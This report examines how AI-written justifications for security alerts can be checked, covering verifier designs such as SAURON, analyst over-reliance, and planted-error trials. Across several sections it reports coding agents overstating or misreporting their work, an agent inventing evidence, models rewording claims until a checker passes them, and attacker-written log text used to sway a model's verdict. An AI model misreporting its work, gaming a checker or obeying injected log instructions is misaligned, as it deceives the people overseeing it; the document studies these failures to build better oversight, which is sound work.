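Microsoft's cloud identity service flags "atypical travel", which Microsoft defines as two sign-ins from distant places, at least one of which may also be unusual for the user. Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risky sign-ins lists innocent explanations. The user may have travelled, the company's VPN may make them appear to be in another city, or their job may involve using the sign-in's IP address. The guide recommends marking the sign-in as safe in each of these cases.

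An analyst needs evidence that someone other than the user made the sign-in before calling it a takeover. The guide suggests comparing the device, application and address with the user's past activity, and asking the user, though an intruder may control the user's email. It treats a large download from a new location as a strong sign of compromise.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the company's logs contain 200 such pairs of sign-ins a month, and two involve stolen accounts. A pair on its own then means a 1% chance of a takeover. If a large download follows half of the takeovers but only one in a hundred innocent pairs, finding such a download raises the chance to about 34%. The justification could then reasonably say "possible account takeover", but the records would still not establish one.

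The same problem arises with simpler claims. *Replayable Financial Agents*, a 2026 paper on checking AI agents in finance, gives the example of a report that an account exceeded its limit. In that example, the account, the balance and the limit can all match the source even if the balance was below the limit.

Overstatement appears to be common in agents' reports on their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 339 false or unsupported claims from real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, and in 13.3% it misreported an action, a number or a test result. One agent really did merge some changes, pass 225 tests and upload the result before reporting "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project. These percentages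 cover only claims that a user challenged and the agent then withdrew or corrected, and users may notice a failed task more readily than a wrong number.

### How SAURON checks a claim

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, the most detailed published design for checking such inferences. SAURON was built to grade the finished work of AI agents. It receives a list of criteria, the agent's final response, the trace (a record of the agent's messages and tool calls) and the final state of the agent's files and data, and decides whether the agent met each criterion.

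In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent replies that it has updated the report. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data.

1. A language model called the investigator searches the trace and the files. It proposes a claim *x* with an evidence type *t*, such as "stored value" or "order of two events", and a source locator ℓ, which identifies where the evidence is. The paper writes this as *a* = (*x*, *t*, ℓ).
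2. Software uses the locator to retrieve the evidence from its original source. If it can't, it rejects the claim.
3. Where the claim is exact, software compares it with the source mechanically. It can test a stored value, the order of two events, or whether the agent called a particular tool.
4. A claim that needs interpretation goes to a separate model call, the faithfulness checker. This call receives only the claim and the cited passage, and must decide whether the passage fully supports the claim without added facts or assumptions.
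5. The investigator proposes a verdict on the criterion, citing the claims that passed. SAURON accepts the verdict only if those claims support it.

In the example, the report gives the Amazon total as $1,147, but the account data give $1,832.48. Both claims pass, and together they support the verdict that the agent did not meet the criterion. SAURON returns rejected claims and verdicts to the investigator with a reason, and keeps the rejected claims on file.

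Applied to the sign-ins, this method would separate the observation from the inference.

| Claim | Evidence cited | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| j.meyer's account signed in from Lisbon at 14:05 | Lisbon sign-in record | Passes a mechanical comparison |
| The Lisbon sign-in came 40 minutes after the one from Hamburg | Both sign-in records | Passes once software subtracts the times |
| Somebody other than j.meyer signed in from Lisbon | Both sign-in records | The faithfulness checker should reject it |

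The account takeover verdict depends on the third claim, so the verdict would fail until the investigator found better evidence. The investigator would also have to cite any background facts the checker needs, such as the company's list of VPN addresses, because the checker sees nothing else. This isolation keeps the investigator's earlier reasoning from influencing the checker.

SAURON shortens a cited passage to 12,000 characters by keeping the beginning and the end, so it could cut a decisive record from the middle of a long search result before the checker reads it. It also has an extra test for criteria containing words such as "all" or "none", which checks whether the evidence covers every case. This test suits claim (e), that no other host contacted the address, but by default it runs only when SAURON is judging at least eight criteria together.

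### Results and ablations

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on personal-assistant tasks and on general research and programming tasks, but not on security alerts. In the results below, the underlying model is GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | SAURON | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 personal-assistant runs | F1 of 0.96 | F1 of 0.92 |
| 637 runs with an injected fault, each paired with a clean control | 97% of faults caught, 2% of controls flagged | 84% caught, 13% flagged |
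| 117 research runs with real errors | Weighted F1 of 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 31 programming runs with real errors | Weighted F1 of 0.68 | 0.61 |

SAURON's strongest rival on the human-labelled criteria was Gandalf, an agent that inspects the final files but not the trace. SAURON cost 23% less to run than Gandalf. Autorubric, another rival, received the full trace and still caught fewer faults, so access to the evidence was not enough on its own.

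The ablations used 860 decisions from the first two tests. Removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, by far the largest drop. Accepting every claim whose source could be retrieved, without checking its content, lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Switching off only the faithfulness checker also lowered F1 by 0.03. Sending exact claims to the model instead of comparing them mechanically did not change F1.

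Most of SAURON's accuracy therefore came from finding the relevant evidence, and less came from checking the inferences. The result for mechanical comparison may not hold for triage, because exact claims were fairly rare in the test, while security justifications are full of hashes, addresses and process names. Comparing these mechanically also takes little compute and gives the same answer every time.

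The researchers reviewed all 65 criteria on which SAURON and the human labels disagreed. All but three of the disagreements were about how to interpret the criterion, and in 48 SAURON applied it more strictly than the people did. For example, it failed one agent for writing "next billing May 22" without the year. It made a more serious error when it accepted a project milestone labelled "LLC filed" as support for a claim that someone had filed the company's papers. A SOC could expect similar disagreements over words such as "beaconing" and "compromised" unless it defined them for the checker.

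### Flags per thousand claims

Suppose a SOC checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported, and the checker performs as SAURON did on injected faults. It would catch 48.5 of the unsupported claims on average (0.97 × 50) and miss one or two. It would also wrongly flag 19 of the 950 supported claims (0.02 × 950). An analyst would receive about 68 flags, 28% of them mistaken.

These rates may well not carry over to alert justifications. The 97% and 2% describe SAURON's decisions about criteria, including its search for evidence, and each test case had one criterion aimed at the injected fault, a hint that is missing when checking a justification. The researchers also excluded cases with ambiguous evidence, but such evidence is normal in triage. SAURON scored much lower on real errors, although that test also required it to distinguish 21 kinds of error, so the scores are not directly comparable.

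Injected faults can differ in kind from natural ones. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents that trace faults in data systems, compared the two. Its ten real incidents were almost all logic mistakes that produced no error message, while its injected faults were more varied and often visible. The three models tested ranked the same on both, but their scores changed. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue more generally in *Mycelium* that a hallucination detection score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so it can't be assumed to hold in another setting.

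False alarms can be the main problem. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector for false statements in scientific peer reviews, trained entirely on artificial errors. It found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%, which implies about 250 mistaken flags.

Natural reports are a better guide. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra and gave it 409 real coding reports containing 2,356 claims that human annotators could judge. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. The same model caught only 60% of the unfaithful claims when given a one-sentence request to find them. The table applies both sets of rates to the SOC's 1,000 claims.

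| | SAURON, injected faults | FaithDetector, natural reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught, out of 50 | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| Unsupported claims missed | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Sound claims flagged, out of 950 | 19 | 21 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 28% | 33% |

The number of flags hardly changes, but more than four times as many claims are missed. Even these rates come from programming. FaithDetector's precision was higher in the original test, at 91%, because about a fifth of the claims there were unfaithful, compared with the 5% assumed here.

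Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from rejecting ordinary inferences. In one case, it flagged a report's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. But the file had been absent beforehand, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. A triage checker this strict might reject the claim that a program was on a laptop when the log shows only that it ran there.

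### Shared errors

If the checker is a language model, it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the justification. For example, both may have learned that a login from a new country usually means a stolen password. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. Choosing a checker from another company only partly solves this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a different kind of automated judge from another vendor.

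The benefit of a second checker depends on how many of the first checker's misses it shares. If each checker misses 3% of unsupported claims and their misses are independent, only 0.09% of those claims will get past both. If they miss the same claims, 3% will still get through.

SAURON's results show no obvious leniency towards related models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the personal-assistant tasks. As checkers, newer Claude models wrongly passed between 38 and 60 unmet criteria. Among checkers from other developers, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 each wrongly passed 51, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed 21. This is weak evidence either way because the models also differ in ability, and Sanayei and colleagues did not test the question systematically.

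Isolating the checker from the writer's account of the case helps keep it from repeating errors in that account. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, reviewing a decision in the same context made triage worse, so their AIDA system keeps the challenger's reasoning separate. Even with isolation, both models can make the same errors because of what they learned in training. Mechanical comparisons avoid this problem. For claims that can't be checked mechanically, a SOC can have people label a sample and count how often the writer and checker are both wrong.

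### Repeated attempts

SAURON lets the investigator revise a rejected claim, and a triage system could do the same with a rejected justification. But a model that keeps rewriting may find wording that passes without being better supported. If a checker accepts a given unsupported claim 3% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

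Repeated attempts can get more wrong answers past a check. In an experiment reported in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), an attacker tried to get program changes known to be wrong past a project's tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) used a learned checker to choose the best of many candidate answers. The true quality of the chosen answers peaked at about 512 candidates and had collapsed by 2,048, while the checker's scores kept rising. This did not happen when the answers were chosen with a check that ran the code. A triage system would make only a handful of attempts, so a collapse is unlikely, but a smaller effect like the one in the first experiment is plausible.

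In these examples, either the agent was trying to pass the check or software was selecting hard for answers that passed. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studied an agent that designed machine-learning systems and explained its choices. The checker tested each explanation by undoing the choice and measuring whether performance fell. When the agent could run such tests before submitting, it made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed on four of six datasets. The explanations also held up less well on new data. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because their scoring method may account for some of the decline.

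Besides limiting the number of attempts, a triage system can add a final check by a second model, without showing its objections to the writer. Including the record's contents in a rejection, such as "the parent process is explorer.exe", also helps the writer correct the fact. A writer that receives only "claim not supported" may just soften the sentence.

### Omitted evidence

A checker that examines claims one at a time can pass a justification that leaves out the most important fact. The sentence about j.meyer might cite both sign-ins correctly but omit a record showing that the Lisbon address belongs to the company's VPN, and the checker would flag nothing because no claim is false.

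Asking a model whether anything is missing works badly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI-written notes of medical consultations, using pairs of notes that differed by one error. It measured how often a model gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the request and taking votes among several answers did not produce a usable detector.

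Listing the facts first worked better, though it still missed most of the notes with omissions. The model extracted the facts established by the consultation, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another version, which put the whole procedure in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

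Logs make the first step harder, because a consultation has one transcript while a SIEM may hold millions of irrelevant records. A SOC could instead write a short list of questions for each type of alert. For atypical travel, Microsoft's guide supplies most of them: whether the address belongs to a VPN, whether the user is travelling, whether the device is registered, and whether other risky activity followed. Software can then require each question to have either an answer with a citation or a statement that nobody checked. SAURON in effect already works this way, starting from a list of criteria and looking for the evidence each one needs. The list will not catch omitted facts that its questions don't cover.

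### Log text written by an attacker

A justification can quote a log record exactly and still mislead, because the record itself may contain false information. This problem is more common in security logs than in most sources, because they record the actions of people who may be trying to deceive the reader. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that attackers deliberately write the contents of many log fields. For example, a web server usually records whatever browser name the visitor's software supplies. The log entry shows that the visitor supplied the name, but the name may be false.

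An attacker who controls the text in a log field can also use it to try to influence the model's verdict once that field enters the prompt. In the *Poisoning the Watchtower* experiments, models were much more vulnerable when summarising logs than when classifying them, which matters for systems that condense search results before reaching a verdict. An isolated checker is also exposed because it reads the same passage. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written to sway SAURON could mislead its model-based checks.

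One precaution is to tell the checking model that all evidence is untrusted. The prompt in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) does this, and also tells the model not to follow any instruction found in the evidence and to abstain if the evidence is insufficient. A model may not always obey, so the prompt reduces the risk without removing it. Mechanical comparisons are safer because a program that compares two strings doesn't follow instructions in them.

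*Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends dealing with false content by consulting several sources and weighing how trustworthy each one is. In a SOC, this means finding a record that the attacker could not easily have written, preferably from a different machine. Two logs that copied the browser name from the same request count as one source. Software can help by marking fields that come from outside, so that the justification reads "the visitor's software identified itself as" instead of stating the browser as a fact.

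### After a failed check

When a claim fails the check, the triage system can delete it, rewrite it, label it or escalate the alert. The best choice depends on what is wrong with the claim and how much the verdict relies on it.

| Response | Where it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | An invented citation, such as event 4490 | The verdict may lose its support without the reader knowing |
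| Rewrite the claim | An error that the record can correct, such as the wrong parent process | The new version may contain a new error |
| Label the claim | A claim that the available records can't settle | A doubtful statement stays in the case file |
| Escalate the alert | A verdict that depends on the failed claim | Analysts get more work |

Deleting an unsupported claim is simple but can also remove accurate information. One coding agent studied by Yang and colleagues reported adding an explanatory pop-up in seven places but had not yet added it in one of them. Deleting the whole claim would discard the accurate report about the other six. Deletion can also hide the fact that the AI made something up, unless the system keeps the failed version.

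Rewriting a faulty sentence keeps the part that is true. Yang and colleagues recommend stating what the evidence established and what remains to be checked. The sentence about j.meyer would become: "The account signed in from Hamburg and, 40 minutes later, from Lisbon. We have not checked for VPN use or travel." The new text also needs checking, because models can make good passages worse while fixing bad ones. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that AI research agents are unreliable at revising reports over several rounds.

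A label needs to separate "cannot check" from "fail", which SAURON's verdicts don't do. SAURON counts a criterion as unmet if it is still undecided when its budget runs out, and adds a marker that evidence was missing. This is a cautious way to grade agents but a poor fit for triage, where the record may have expired. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a later design for checking completed agent runs, lists unresolved points alongside its verdict and evidence.

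Escalating every alert with a failed claim would waste analysts' time on false flags. If justifications make eight claims each and the checker wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, about 15% of entirely sound justifications would contain a flag (1 − 0.98⁸, assuming independent errors). A better rule is to remove the failed claims and check whether the rest still support the verdict. If the verdict was to close the alert and the remaining claims no longer justify that, the alert should go to an analyst or back for another search. If the verdict was to escalate, an analyst will see the alert anyway, so the system only needs to correct the text before the analyst reads it.

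## Whether analysts catch false evidence themselves

Automatic checks take work to build and sometimes flag correct claims, so an organisation might rely on its analysts instead. An analyst who opens event 4471 will see explorer.exe where the justification names Word. This approach assumes that analysts have time to open the cited records, do open them, notice when a record contradicts a claim, and are not swayed by the model's verdict.

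Weaknesses in the assumptions compound. If an analyst opens 70% of the cited records and spots 80% of the mismatches in them, they will catch only 56% of the misquotes. A shortage of time or a persuasive verdict could lead them to open fewer records and miss more mismatches.

### Opening the cited records

Security staff generally say they distrust language models. Nath and colleagues studied Reddit posts from three cybersecurity forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 58 posts that gave an opinion on reliability, 55 were negative, as were 41 of the 47 on letting the tools act alone. Posters who had adopted a tool mentioned scripts and reports more often than triage, perhaps because scripts and reports are easier to verify.

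These posts show what people say about checking, which may differ from what they do. One self-described senior analyst advised others to "trust but verify", but also reported that a language model had cut average triage time from about 45 minutes to under two, which leaves little time for verification.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. Almost all rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks, and a few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. One SOC manager predicted that staff would skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip another, until the model was making the decisions without anyone noticing. The researchers caution that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check, so more of them could be skipping checks than admitted it.

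The closest study of analysts' actual behaviour is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), by the University of South Florida researchers whose earlier agent handled the SteamCleanup ticket. They gave a later version to experienced analysts in a university SOC and compared its drafts with the reports that six of the analysts filed on 108 real tickets. These six used the draft's text unchanged on 35 tickets and in part on another 63. They sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 tickets and asked for raw evidence on six.

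Analysts may have checked more than their few questions suggest, because the interface showed every tool result as it arrived. They also added their own screenshots to 51 reports, which suggests they had visited at least one source. The study has no count of the cited records they opened.

### Time to check

TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%. That is about 229 investigations per person per day, or about two minutes each, even if all seven worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing else. The survey's sponsor sells AI for security operations and benefits if security teams look overloaded, and some of the investigations may have been partly automated. Still, the actual time per investigation would have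 to be several times longer for analysts to routinely open every citation.

To check the justification for FIN-LT-07, an analyst has to open two events, find the threat-intelligence result and inspect the search behind claim (e). If this requires logging in to three products, the analyst may well stop after the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. The task was unrelated to security, but the effect probably carries over to analysts with a queue of alerts.

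AI can also free up time for checking. The South Florida analysts said the agent saved them time, and one of them used that time to look deeper into tickets. But in ten of the posts that Nath and colleagues collected, people complained about the work of verifying or correcting a model's output, and one wrote that their team put nearly four times as much effort into this as into incidents.

### Noticing errors

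Analysts can find many errors when someone asks them to look. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) ran a series of experiments with 18 Google security analysts, most of whom had more than ten years' experience. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model now well out of date, summarise the investigation notes from 50 closed incidents. Analysts read the notes, then chose between the model's summary and the one a colleague had written at the time.

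In 211 comparisons, reviewers preferred a colleague's summary to the model's 61% of the time. They reported factual errors in 42% of the model's summaries and 4% of the human ones, and missing details in 35% of the model's. One AI summary gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. Another said a support engineer had told a user to change their passwords, when a security analyst had recommended this to the engineer.

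Conditions for catching errors were unusually favourable, because the analysts had the notes open, a second summary to compare, and instructions to judge accuracy. They spent a median of 3 minutes 23 seconds on each pair. The study had no answer key, so the 42% covers only the errors they noticed.

In a second experiment, analysts edited 75 AI drafts and made at least a small factual correction to 59% of them. Two analysts who had not taken part then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries, and preferred the edited ones in 77% of 150 comparisons. Editing seems to help, since reviewers had preferred the unedited AI summaries only 39% of the time. But these figures measure preference, and the edited drafts were also longer and more detailed than the human summaries. Nobody counted the errors left in the edited drafts, and Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts could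 miss some.

Analysts who edit a draft instead of writing their own may also lose a chance to notice errors. One participant valued writing summaries because it forced them to check that they had followed every lead and that the account made sense as a whole. Someone who receives a finished account has less reason to make these checks.

The South Florida study reports one confirmed case of invented evidence. An alert concerned a pattern of domain names used by a tunnelling service, which makes a private machine reachable from the internet. The agent's draft named a domain that fitted the pattern but did not appear in the alert or any tool result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the domain had come from. Banstola and colleagues interpret this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. However, this is only one case, and they did not independently assess the accuracy of the drafts,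 so the study cannot show how many inventions went unnoticed.

### When the AI says "safe"

Antipov (2026) reported that analysts given a "safe" verdict by an AI missed three times as many attacks as those working without it. The article, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, appeared on the Russian site SecurityLab in October 2026. The claim probably comes from a randomised trial by Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, whose figures closely match. Bono works at Microsoft, and the trial tested a Microsoft product.

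The participants were 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. They worked from screenshots, message text, lists of links and safe copies of attachments. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open a short explanation. A control group of 52 had no AI help. The remaining 59 received the emails in the order the agent chose but did not know an AI was involved.

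The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. To make an attack look safe, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation from a similar harmless email. Each analyst's queue included one attack labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. The table shows how often the analysts' own answers were wrong.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers with the agent | Wrong answers without it |
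|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Attack | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

The ratio in the news report comes from the last row, and is 2.7 when calculated from these percentages. The difference is statistically significant, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the comparison is based on roughly 25 misses against 9. The differences in the first and third rows are not significant. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. They were still a poor safeguard against false malicious verdicts, because about half of each group got those emails wrong.

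The effect can't be attributed to the word "safe" alone, because the groups also saw the emails in different orders. Analysts with the agent first saw the emails it had flagged, while the control group saw all the emails in random order. By the time the analysts with the agent reached the misjudged attack, they expected the remaining emails to be harmless. Results from the group that had the same order without the verdicts could have separated the two causes, but the paper does not report them for the planted errors.

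It was also fairly sensible to believe the agent. Bono had told the analysts that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues. Among the 20 emails with that verdict, accepting it spared an analyst about four false alarms on average and added 0.29 missed attacks. By those figures, deferring to the agent is better unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The trial gave four points for catching an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, and it also rewarded speed.

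The product already closes emails that it judges harmless, and Bono argues that showing them to analysts would achieve little because analysts mostly agree with the agent. The same finding suggests that a SOC may not be able to rely on its analysts to catch wrongly closed alerts.

The trial says less about false evidence than about false verdicts. Bono made sure that the borrowed explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails, so there was no equivalent of a record that contradicts the text. Analysts who compare a citation with its record might do better than these participants did. They would have to open the record first, and a verdict of "safe" gives them less reason to. The participants spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each attack when they had the agent, up from 1.9 without it, and 1.8 minutes on each harmless email, down from 2.4, although the second change was not significant.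 (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals for the whole queue only as minutes.)

AI help can improve overall accuracy even if people miss its mistakes, because a tool that is usually right raises the average. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) found that analysts using a product from Dropzone AI were 22 to 29% more accurate and 45 to 61% faster. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), the study randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the product on two simulated alerts.

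### What experienced analysts add

Analysts also know things about their organisation that no log contains. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. Every record it cited could have been real and correctly quoted, so checking the records would not have exposed the mistake, but anyone who knew the backup schedule would have rejected the conclusion immediately.

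Analysts in the South Florida tickets also did not accept everything the agent wrote. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from the same rule about tunnelling domains. Students on a university network set up such tunnels all the time, but the agent had no tool for finding that out. Analysts also removed the recommended action from 34 reports while keeping most of the investigation.

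In another case, an alert included a malware sample's hash as background. In its draft, the agent treated the sample as if it had been found on the machine, although it also wrote that no matching process had been found there. The analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Looking up the hash on VirusTotal would have returned a genuine result, so that check alone would not have exposed the error.

However, nobody independently confirmed the analysts' decisions. If one of the 15 tunnels had belonged to an intruder, the same local knowledge would have led an analyst to dismiss it.

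Experience helps most when a claim looks odd, but false evidence often looks plausible. The invented domain fitted the alert's pattern. Word launching PowerShell is a familiar sign of attack, so claim (b) may convince an expert more than a beginner. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, which would be a problem for tools meant to help junior staff. But in Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than more experienced analysts did, probably because juniors spend more of their working day on reported emails.

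### Presenting the evidence

If checking takes too much effort, a better display could reduce it. The South Florida researchers tried this during their study. At first the agent described its lookups in text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then had the software, not the language model, capture a screenshot of each source's page and attach it to the draft. Analysts used the agent on three tickets in the four weeks before the change and on 105 in the two months after it. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those later reports.

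A screenshot lets an analyst see the detection count without logging in to another service, and the model cannot alter it. Anyone who looked at it would have seen that the count in claim (d) was false. But an analyst can't tell from the screenshot whether the model looked up the wrong hash or searched too short a period. The study measured how much analysts used the drafts, not how many errors they caught. The screenshots may have made checking quicker, or may have reassured analysts who then didn't read them.

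Later in the study, the researchers changed the layout of the default report but not the agent's tools or procedure. The median similarity between the draft and the filed report was 94.2% on the 15 tickets with the new layout, compared with 69.8% on the 38 with the old one. Differences in analysts and tickets may explain part of the gap. But analysts evidently accept a draft more readily when they like its layout, whatever the quality of its evidence.

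Links to raw records should reduce effort as screenshots do, if each link opens the exact record and highlights the relevant field. Research outside security gives some support for this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to other software's findings, summarises earlier studies of people. These found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A citation that opens event 4471 at the parent field makes checking easy in this way, unlike a fluent paragraph about why the activity looks malicious.

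The same summary reports that people rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A triage tool could show analysts the alert and the records, and reveal the model's verdict only after they enter a provisional one. None of the SOC studies described here tried this. Deciding first would use up much of the time the model saves, so a SOC might reserve it for a random sample of alerts, or for those the model recommends closing.

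### Marking claims as verified

Software could compare each claim with its log record and show the result beside the claim. Analysts could then focus on the claims labeled as failed and skip those marked "verified", but skipping a claim is useful only if its mark is right.

None of the analyst studies above tested such a mark, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes research on how trust signals affect analysts' decisions as scarce. Bono's result is a reason for concern because a "not malicious" verdict works much like a mark indicating that no further checking is needed.

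Whether the mark does net harm depends on what share of false claims receive it. Let *s* be that share, *m*₀ the share of false claims that analysts miss when they have no automatic check, and *m*₁ the share they miss among false claims marked as verified. If analysts deal correctly with every claim the check rejects, they miss *s* × *m*₁ of the false claims with the check and *m*₀ without it. The check therefore makes things worse if *s* is greater than *m*₀/*m*₁. If the mark raised misses from 17% to 46%, as the agent's verdict did for emails, the check would make things worse if more than 37% of false claims passed it.

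A check that compares only fields and counts could exceed that. It does not catch overstated evidence, which was the main fault in the false alarms that Anand and colleagues read closely.

Changing the mark's wording could reduce the danger. For claim (e), the mark could give the period searched instead of the word "verified". For claim (a), "matches event 4471" is safer than a green tick because it does not suggest that the software has classified the activity as malicious. Omitting the marks would not remove the problem, since people also tend to overlook faults that an automated aid does not flag.

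A SOC could test these displays on its own analysts with Bono's method. It would plant a known error, such as a wrong parent process, in a small share of justifications, randomly vary the display, and record how often analysts caught the error before the ticket closed. It would then have to correct the planted errors so that none stayed in a case file. About 40 planted errors per display would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in Bono's trial.
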